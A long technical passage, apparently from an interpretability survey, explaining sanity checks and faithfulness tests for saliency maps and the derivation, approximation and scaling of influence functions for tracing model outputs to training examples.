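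Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ between a trained network and a random one. In one task, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed the parameter test on this task, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. It also passed when the image contained a digit and a shape and the network had to identify one of them. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the parameter test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. They also suspected that, on suitable tasks, the test is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

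Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the parameter test gives noisy methods such as the plain gradient an unfair advantage. The test rewards maps that change a lot, and pure noise changes completely every time. They proved that noise unrelated to the image gets close to the best possible score on the usual measure of similarity.

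Binder and colleagues showed that randomising the upper layers preserves much of a network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the upper layers do. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues also tested maps by blurring highly ranked regions of 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

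The argument about upper layers does not explain why guided backpropagation maps still look the same at the final stage of the parameter test, when every layer is random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument about the task may explain this. Neither group disputes the principle that a map should depend on the network, and Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a pass-or-fail check. Failing it on one dataset is a reason for caution about using the method on that dataset, but how much the maps change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

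### What the scores cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, addresses the question with a proof. The proof covers every method that satisfies the completeness axiom and is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of the scores for each function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages over orders as the Shapley–Shubik method does, have both properties. The proof also assumes that the network belongs to a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

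Functions of a single feature x show why these properties cause trouble. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Function | Score for x | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 |
| min(1.5x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 |
| min(x, 1 − x) | 0 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The first three functions therefore all score 1, although a small increase in x would raise the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. The last function scores 0 even though it responds to x as strongly as the first. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many features, because each feature's part of a sum can be scored separately.

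Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to say whether the output is rising or falling. The first and third functions both have this score, so she must treat them alike. If she answers "rising" 70% of the time, she is right 70% of the time about the first and 30% about the third. The two figures always add up to 100%, so her accuracy on at least one of the functions is no better than a coin toss. The same argument applies to spurious features, so a network may still rely on the marker on an X-ray even if the marker's score is zero.

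Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these methods can fail in this way, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice. The theorem also doesn't affect the use Integrated Gradients was designed for, which is dividing up the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Nor does it apply to the plain gradient for very small changes, since the gradient measures the slope directly, but the gradient isn't a reliable guide to larger changes. Defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly also avoids the problem. For example, a doctor who wonders whether the marker matters could blank it out, run the network again and compare the outputs.

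#### Features that carry the same information

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features together. For an X-ray, this could mean one score for a whole cloudy patch instead of thousands for its pixels.

Correlated features also make maps unstable across retraining. Suppose two features always have equal values in the training data. One network might use only the first and another only the second, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking places the feature a network uses above the one it ignores, so no single ranking can be faithful to both networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this in a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Here, unlike in Bilodeau's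 theorem, "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features.

*Signal or noise* measured this kind of instability in networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained networks on the same data from different random starting points. All of them performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to use a map to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease, though it need not be one for someone studying a particular network, since a faithful map should reflect what that network relies on.

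A feature can also matter to a network without having any connection with the label. For example, the brightness of a lung might depend on both the tissue and the exposure of the film, while an empty corner shows the exposure alone. A good network could subtract one from the other:

f = lung brightness − corner brightness

The corner alone contains no information about pneumonia, but its gradient is −1, equal in magnitude to the lung's. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the plain gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. These scores are faithful because the network does use the corner, but a doctor would be wrong to take them as evidence of a shortcut.

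### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues could recognise the tag as a shortcut as soon as they looked at the corner. Other shortcuts are harder to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, and tests whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to a user who doesn't already know about it.

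They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a false clue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They then tested each network by adding the clue to images that it had assigned to other classes. If the network switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the clue. They used networks that switched less than 10% of the time as normal ones for comparison.

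The team tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation under several conditions:

- When they knew about the clue and used images that contained it, the maps could reveal a visible clue such as the tag. They were less effective for the blurred background.
- When the images did not contain the clue, the maps could not reliably separate the networks that had learned the shortcut from the normal ones.
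- When a normal network received an image with the clue, its map sometimes highlighted the clue anyway, which would be a false alarm.

The second condition is the common one in practice. A doctor who examines maps of ordinary X-rays is unlikely to notice that the network would respond to a tag if none of those X-rays contains one. Under the third condition, highlighting over a tag is not enough evidence of a shortcut either.

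The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They saw a classifier's predictions for dog breeds, usually with an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier. Those who weren't warned about possible false clues could not detect the faulty classifiers with any of the methods, which included SmoothGrad and a ranking of training examples. Among those who were warned, the only method that helped was one that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only when the false clue was visible.

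*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation carries information about an unknown shortcut, and argues more optimistically that some methods may be effective. But this information is useful only if the user can recognise it, and the 200 participants mostly could not. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to start with a suspected feature, find inputs that contain it, and make the map for the class it is likely to favour.

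### Removing parts of the input

The most common tests of faithfulness remove or restore parts of the input in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the network's output should fall quickly in a deletion test as the top-ranked parts are removed. An insertion test starts from an empty input, and the output should rise quickly as the top-ranked parts are restored. Researchers usually report the average output over all the steps, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

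The function f = min(1, x₁) + 0.1·x₂ from the discussion of saturation shows how this works. At the input (2, 3), the plain gradient ranks x₂ first, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranks x₁ first. The result depends on what "removing" a feature means:

| Order of removal | Output when removal sets features to (0, 0) | Output when removal sets features to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1.3 → 0.3 → 0 | 1.3 → 1.3 → 1 |
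| x₂, then x₁ | 1.3 → 1 → 0 | 1.3 → 1 → 1 |

Replacing features with zeros favours Integrated Gradients, and replacing x₁ with 1 favours the plain gradient. The test has the same weakness as the choice of baseline, because the replacement values can determine which method performs better.

Another objection is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares may lower the network's output because the image looks strange, even if the squares hide nothing important. The test would then count the drop as evidence that the map is accurate. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that the altered images are still partly implausible.

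A retraining test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is designed to avoid the problem. Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a large loss of accuracy suggests that those pixels contained useful information. Researchers also remove random pixels for comparison. ROAR takes a lot of computation, since each method and each share of pixels requires another round of training. It also tests a different network from the one the maps explain. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, the new network can learn to use the second and lose no accuracy, which would make a correct map look wrong.

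#### Results for language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much the method of removal matters for language models. They kept the 20% of tokens that a map ranked highest and removed the rest in one of two ways. Deletion simply drops the other tokens. Infill replaces them with tokens from other texts, after filtering out words that would reveal the answer. The share of the original prediction that survives is

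(score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with the full input − score with empty input)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being a positive review, against 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, which retains 79% of the full text's gain over the empty text. Replacing the other words by infill instead gives 0.61, which retains 39% of the gain.

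These percentages mean little without a comparison, because random tokens might do just as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compared the tokens selected using the map with 50 random sets of the same size. Their "win rate" is the share of random sets that the map's tokens beat, with 50% expected by chance. They measured it for attention weights and gradients in seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

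For Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, the ranking of the two methods depended on how the words were removed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and the gradient had 83.7%. Under infill, attention fell to 42.6%, worse than chance, while the gradient barely changed, at 83.4%. On long film reviews, attention in the same model did better under infill (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%), perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves very broken text. The two tests sometimes agreed. On the sentence task, attention in a Qwen model scored about 77% under both, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a high score on only one test.

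Across the English datasets, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50% under deletion. Some were close enough to 50% that they may reflect chance, but others were far below it. Most involved gradients, which often highlighted words such as "a" at the start of a sentence instead of the words that carried the meaning.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared the maps with the words that people had marked as important. In three of the models, a map's agreement with those words had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value), so a map that looked sensible to a human reader was no more likely to be faithful.

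#### Results for models that read images and text

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports insertion and deletion tests on models that answer questions about whether an object appears in a picture. It compares a search that only runs the model on masked images with two methods that need access to the model's internals. These are LLaVA-CAM, a class activation method, and IGOS++, which uses backward passes to find the best mask. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model.

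| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.774 |
| IGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.371 |

Deleting regions in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order, if both tests fill the masked areas the same way. A random ranking should therefore have equal insertion and deletion scores on average. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ each had almost equal insertion and deletion scores, so by this test their rankings were little better than random.

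The size of the search's lead is harder to interpret. At each step, the search picks the region that most increases the model's score for the answer, which is what the insertion test measures, so it was bound to do well on that test. Its lead on deletion is more convincing because the search did not optimise for deletion directly.

### Training networks to give better maps

Some researchers change the network instead of the method. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images to steady their saliency maps under input noise, but this made the maps less steady by another measure, which compares the change in a map with the change in the output. For pictures of clothing, this measure of instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 with plain gradient maps. They then added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps, which lowered it to 11.8, still worse than with ordinary training.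 On ImageNette, the blurring reduced accuracy further, to 66.6%.

In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Basu and Chakraborty's results, though from language models, are a reason to be careful with such ratings. Bhusal and colleagues also ran a removal test, which indicated that the blurring had not made the maps less faithful.

Training can also make removing part of the input less disruptive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model learned by filling in masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its effect gives the model a familiar input that means "no information here". Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power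 in training. The approach requires developers to plan for explanations before training begins, so it can't help with the many models that already exist.

### Which tests can an outsider run?

The tests differ in how much access they require:

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible with black-box access? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a suspected shortcut | Outputs for edited inputs | Yes |
| Deletion and insertion | A map, and output scores for altered inputs | Yes, once the map exists |
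| Parameter test | The weights, and the ability to change them and run the result | No |
| Label test | The training data and training code | No |
| ROAR | The training data and training code, and a map for every image | No |
| Planting a false clue | The training data and training code | No |

An outsider can check a published saliency map with a deletion test even if the model is private, provided the system accepts altered inputs and returns probabilities. If the model's weights are open, they can also run the parameter test. The label test and ROAR require the training data.

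An outsider could instead run these last two tests on a public dataset, using a network of the same design. That would give evidence about the saliency method, but the result might not hold for the developer's model. Yona and Greenfeld found that guided backpropagation could fail on one task and pass on another.

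## How does an influence function trace an output to training examples?

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and see what changes, which is called leave-one-out retraining. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024) describes the idea in three steps: reduce one example's weight slightly, use calculus to find how fast the model responds, and extend that rate in a straight line to zero weight.

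### Deriving the formula

Training on n examples z₁, …, zₙ looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n. Koh and Liang start by giving one example z a small extra weight ε:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero. All gradients in this derivation are with respect to the parameters.

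∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε × ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes. Differentiating it at ε = 0 gives

H × dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The term ∇L(z, θ̂) comes from the extra weight on z, and H × dθ̂/dε is the change in the training gradient as the parameters move in response. The two must cancel, so

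dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the shift in the parameters per unit of added weight. To find the effect on a particular output, choose a query q, such as a new X-ray with its label, and multiply by the gradient of its loss:

dL(q, θ̂)/dε = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z altogether means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the query's loss is then

(1/n) × ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

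The gradient of the training example's loss gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. This gradient is large when the model fits the example badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have more influence. The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points, because the parameters move very little in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The gradient of the query's loss determines whether the movement affects the query. An example can shift the parameters a long way and still have no influence on a given X-ray if that X-ray's loss doesn't depend on the direction of the shift.

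In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the influence function as the gradient of a model's output with respect to the weights on the training examples. This gradient has one entry per training example, as a plain saliency map has one entry per pixel. In general, computing it requires differentiating through the whole training process. The formula above avoids this only by assuming that training ends at a minimum.

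#### Sign conventions

Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang's score is the effect on the query's loss of *adding* weight to a training example, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, switched to the effect of *removing* weight, so a positive score marks a helpful one. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also use the removal version, as do Han and colleagues. All the figures below are for removal.

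### A worked example

Suppose we train a one-parameter model, y = θx, on three points, A(1, 1), B(1, 5) and C(2, 3), with the loss ½(θx − y)². With respect to θ, the loss at each point has gradient x(θx − y) and second derivative x².

The three gradients add up to 6θ − 12, which is zero at θ = 2, so training ends there. The gradients of A, B and C at that point are 1, −3 and 2. Their second derivatives are 1, 1 and 4, so the Hessian of the average loss is the mean of these, 2.

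Take (1, 0) as the query. Its loss is ½θ², which is 2 at the fitted value, and its gradient is also 2. For B the formula gives

(1/3) × 2 × (1/2) × (−3) = −1.0

Removing B should therefore lower the query's loss by 1.0. Refitting the line to A and C gives θ = 1.4 and a loss of 0.98, which is 1.02 lower. The table compares the predictions with the results of refitting for all three points.

| Removed point | Gradient | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
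|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(1, 1) | 1 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.33 | +0.42 |
| B(1, 5) | −3 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| C(2, 3) | 2 | +0.33 | +1.00 | +0.67 | +2.50 |

All the signs are right. But the scores rank B as the most influential point, when removing C has more than twice the effect.

#### Why the prediction for C fails

Removing C moves θ three times as far as the influence function predicts, because the function removes C's gradient but leaves C's curvature in the Hessian. C contributes 4 of the total curvature of 6 because its x value is larger. In this model, statisticians call that two-thirds share C's leverage.

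Dividing the predicted shift by 1 − h, where h is the leverage, corrects the error. This multiplies the shift by 3 for C and by 1.2 for A and B, which each have a leverage of one sixth. The corrected shifts are 1.00, 0.20 and −0.60, which exactly match the results of refitting. The correction is equivalent to one step of Newton's method with a Hessian that leaves out the removed point. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that this step is exact for a quadratic loss like the one here.

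The rest of the error comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line. A shift of 1 in θ raises ½θ² by 2.5, but the slope at θ = 2 gives only 2. For B, the close match between −1.00 and −1.02 is partly luck, because the two errors nearly cancel. The larger shift lowers the loss by a further 0.2, and the curve of the query's loss adds back 0.18.

Leverages in a linear model like this one add up to the number of parameters, so with one parameter and thousands of examples, nearly all of them are tiny and the correction hardly matters. They are large when there are about as many parameters as examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), another paper by the same pair, applies the correction to logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. They removed groups of up to 5% of the training data for image, email and sound classifiers. Ordinary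 influence functions typically underestimated the effects, as expected when the correction factor is always above 1. If the factor is similar for most examples, the ranking still holds, but on photographs of cats and dogs, ordinary influence functions also put the groups in the wrong order.

### Where the training data enter

Computing the score for B requires B itself, for its gradient, and also A and C, because the Hessian averages the curvature over every training example.

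Suppose someone has the fitted model, θ = 2, but only points A and B. They can still compute the correct gradients, 1 and −3, but they get a Hessian of 1 instead of 2 because they average only the second derivatives for A and B, which are both 1. The estimated response to a unit of weight on either point is therefore twice as large as it should be, and C has no score.

A wrong Hessian can change the ranking of training examples when the model has several parameters. With only one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, so an error rescales every score and the ranking stays the same. For example, suppose a query has gradient (1, 1), and training examples P and Q have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). If the curvature is 1 in both directions, P scores 3 and Q scores 2, leaving out the common factor of 1/n. If the full data would give a curvature of 3 in the first direction, P's score falls to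 1 and Q ranks first.

Koh and Liang found a similar effect in real data. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 seemed helpful and every 1 harmful. This was an artefact of pixel values never being negative, which makes any two images overlap to some extent. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s were harmful, including one that the model treated as very different from the test image.

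### The assumptions

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The derivation also assumes that training has reached that minimum and that removing one example is a small change. The three-point example meets every condition except the last, since each point makes up a third of the data.

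#### Convexity

A strict local minimum of the loss is enough for the influence function formula to apply, and the score then predicts how that particular minimum moves. The loss as a whole can be non-convex, as it is for deep networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses.

Large networks often lack even a strict local minimum. If the example model were y = (a + b)x, every pair with a + b = 2 would fit equally well. The loss would be flat along the line joining those pairs, so the Hessian would have no inverse and the parameter shift would not be unique. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that this is common when a network has more parameters than its data can determine.

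The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. In the one-parameter example, λ = 1 would raise the Hessian from 2 to 3 and shrink the score for B from −1.0 to −0.67. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such fixes also change what the score measures, so it no longer matches leave-one-out retraining.

#### A true minimum

Developers often stop training early, to save money or to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. The gradient is then not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Negative curvature is a serious problem for the formula, because a Hessian of −2 instead of 2 would reverse the sign of every score in the example.

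Koh and Liang partly defend the use of influence functions on models that are close to a minimum but have not reached it. If one adds weight to a training example and takes a single Newton step, the change in the parameters has two parts. The first continues the unfinished training and is the same whichever example receives the weight. The second is the ordinary influence of that example. Influence scores can therefore still compare examples, even though they leave out the first part.

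#### A small change

The predicted effect of removing a group of training examples on a query's loss is the sum of their influence scores. This sum can be far from the actual effect. For B and C, the predicted change in loss is −1.0 + 0.67 = −0.33, but removing both leaves only A, which gives θ = 1 and an actual change of −1.5.

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested the removal of groups of training examples on five datasets, using binary and multiclass logistic regression. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and made many of them from similar examples to try to make the approximation fail. The predicted effects were often badly wrong in size, usually too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the actual effects, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The team also constructed cases where the rankings disagree, so the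 mathematics doesn't guarantee the agreement, which reflects something about real datasets.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's work on Newton steps gives more exact error rates for logistic regression on random data with n examples and d parameters. When one example is removed, the average error of the Newton step grows roughly as d/n², and that of the influence function as d^1.5/n². Both errors shrink quickly as n grows, but the influence function's is larger by a factor of about √d, which increases with model size. Their proof applies when d is much smaller than √n, a condition that large networks are far from meeting.

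### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The number of operations needed to invert it directly is proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building or inverting the matrix.

The influence calculation can use a method that Pearlmutter published in 1994 to multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without constructing the full matrix. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. For each example, computing it takes about as much computation as computing a gradient.

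The order of the calculation also saves work. The formula seems to call for H⁻¹∇L(z) for every training example, but one can compute

s = H⁻¹ × ∇L(q, θ̂)

once for each query and then take its product with each training gradient. In the worked example, s = 2/2 = 1, and the three scores are 1, −3 and 2, each divided by 3. A new query needs a new s.

#### Conjugate gradient

We can find s by minimizing ½tᵀHt − vᵀt over t, where v is the query's gradient. The slope of this function is Ht − v, which is zero when t = H⁻¹v. In the example, the function is t² − 2t, which is lowest at t = 1.

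Conjugate gradient is a standard method for this kind of problem. It needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, and it reaches the exact answer in at most as many steps as there are parameters. A good approximation usually takes far fewer steps, but each step requires a pass through the entire training set, which is slow when the set is large.

#### LiSSA

Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, developed a faster method, LiSSA, for training convex models. Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. It rests on a series for the inverse:

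H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

where I is the identity matrix. One can add up the series step by step, starting from r₀ = v:

rⱼ = v + (I − H) × rⱼ₋₁

The series converges only if the curvature is positive and not too large. In the example H is 2, so the terms alternate between 1 and −1 and the series doesn't converge. Multiplying the loss by 0.25 reduces the Hessian to 0.5. Starting from v = 2, the steps give 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. Multiplying by 0.25 to undo the scaling gives s = 1, as before.

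The method reduces computation by replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen example, which equals H on average. The user must choose how many steps to take and how many runs to average. Agarwal and colleagues' theory requires many runs when the curvature differs widely between directions, but a single run was often enough in their experiments.

LiSSA's settings need more care with deep networks. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that LiSSA may fail to converge if each step samples too few examples, a condition that earlier work had overlooked. It recommends choosing the settings based on the total curvature and the largest curvature in any direction. LiSSA can also take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, so researchers turned to rougher approximations of the Hessian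 for large language models.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang compared their influence scores with the results of retraining on a standard set of handwritten digits. The first model was logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, then retrained without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential training images.

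Koh and Liang then tested a small convolutional network that broke two of the assumptions, because its loss was not convex and it had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. They also did not retrain it from scratch after removing an image, but continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. This keeps the network near its starting point, where the approximation is most likely to hold. Later tests on deeper networks were less favourable.

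Another experiment used a loss with a sharp corner, similar to the corners in ReLU networks. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, uses the loss max(0, 1 − s), where s is large when the model is confidently right. The second derivative of this loss is zero on both sides of the corner, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example is to it, and the influence scores were much too large. Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but computed influence with a smoothed version of the loss, which raised the correlation with retraining to 0.95.

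#### Applications

The practical demonstrations used convex models or networks in which only the last layer was trained. These models meet the assumptions much more closely than a fully trained deep network would.

In one experiment, two classifiers correctly identified the same photograph of a fish. For a support vector machine, the influential training images were those that resembled the photograph pixel by pixel, and fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly hurt it. For the Inception network, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. An influential example can therefore look very different from the query or have a different label.

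Another example concerned a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training set of about 20,000 patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Influence scores made the cause clear. For one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The three who had been readmitted were harmful to that prediction, and the fourth was helpful. The cause was less obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child.

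Influence functions can also be used to attack a model. Differentiating the influence score with respect to a training image's pixels shows how to alter the image to raise the loss on a chosen query. Koh and Liang made imperceptible changes to training images, then retrained the last layer of the Inception network. For 335 of the 591 correctly classified test images, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Altering ten training images for each test image flipped all but one of the 591 predictions.

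Influence scores can also find bad labels without a test set, by using each training example as its own query. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence. Repairing the dataset took fewer checks this way than in random order or in order of training loss, highest first.

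## How are influence functions computed for language models, and what have they found?

For language models with billions of parameters, two steps of the influence calculation require too much computation: applying the inverse Hessian, even with LiSSA, and computing a gradient for every training text that might matter. Grosse and colleagues estimated that searching a whole pretraining corpus (the large body of general text that a model first learns from) would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars in 2023, and that each new query would cost the same again.

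Earlier researchers had applied influence functions to networks with up to about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion by approximating the Hessian and reusing the training gradients for many queries.

### Approximating the Hessian

Grosse and colleagues first replaced the Hessian with a simpler matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters. G never has negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible. For a language model, G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. G can therefore be estimated from gradients alone.

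G is still far too large to store. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a method first developed to speed up training, makes it manageable with two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent, which splits G into one block per layer. It then uses the fact that, for a single token, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢ × sⱼ, where a is the activation entering the layer and s is the signal that backpropagation returns to its output. If a and s are independent, the block becomes

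G(layer) ≈ A ⊗ S

where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. To apply the inverse to a query's gradient, one arranges the gradient in a grid V, with the same shape as the layer's weights, and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has a trillion entries, but A and S have only a million each.

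The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and two kinds of token are equally common. For one kind, a² is 8 and s² is 1, and for the other both are 0. K-FAC multiplies the averages, 4 and 0.5, and gets a curvature of 2. The true average of a²s² is 4, so without damping K-FAC would double every influence score. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives 4 here.

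EK-FAC needs only a sample of the training data for this step, and the result can be reused for every later query. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as LiSSA and at least ten times faster, though they did not check either method against retraining. EK-FAC uses a lot of memory. For a layer with as many inputs as outputs, the extra matrices take three times as much space as the weights. They applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

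### Computing fewer training gradients

One way to compute fewer gradients is to discard most texts first. Grosse and colleagues tried a filter called TF-IDF, which scores each text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query. However, the filter discards texts that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it, and these can be the most interesting ones.

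For most of their work they used query batching instead. A training text's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the data is enough for many queries if the queries' gradients all fit in memory. The team therefore compressed each query's gradient into a matrix of rank 32, which can be stored as two smaller matrices. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this takes 640,000 numbers instead of 100 million, and the influence scores hardly changed. But the training gradients are too large to save, so a query that arrives later needs another pass.

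#### Random projections

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made the training gradients small enough to keep. They treated the trained network as linear in its parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression whose input features are the network's own gradients. They then multiplied each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to k numbers. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting scores as

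τ = φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ

where φ is the query's shortened gradient, Φ has one row for each training example's shortened gradient, and Q weights each example by how far the model's probability for the correct label falls short of 1. The small matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian.

Random projection works because it preserves dot products on average. For example, the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2) have a dot product of 0. Adding the two entries of each gradient gives 3 and 2, whose product is 6. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 3 and −2, whose product is −6. Each product is a poor estimate of the dot product, but their average is 0, which is correct. With more random combinations, the errors tend to cancel.

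With too few combinations, noise can make the ranking unreliable. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), shortening gradients from d numbers to k multiplies the scores of related examples by about k/d, but the bound on the scores of unrelated examples by only about √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, related examples keep about 1% of their original scores, while the bound for unrelated examples falls to about 10% of its original value.

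Park and colleagues' largest language model had 300 million parameters. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a related method, TrackStar, for a model with 8 billion. It processes the gradient of each text, g, in two steps:

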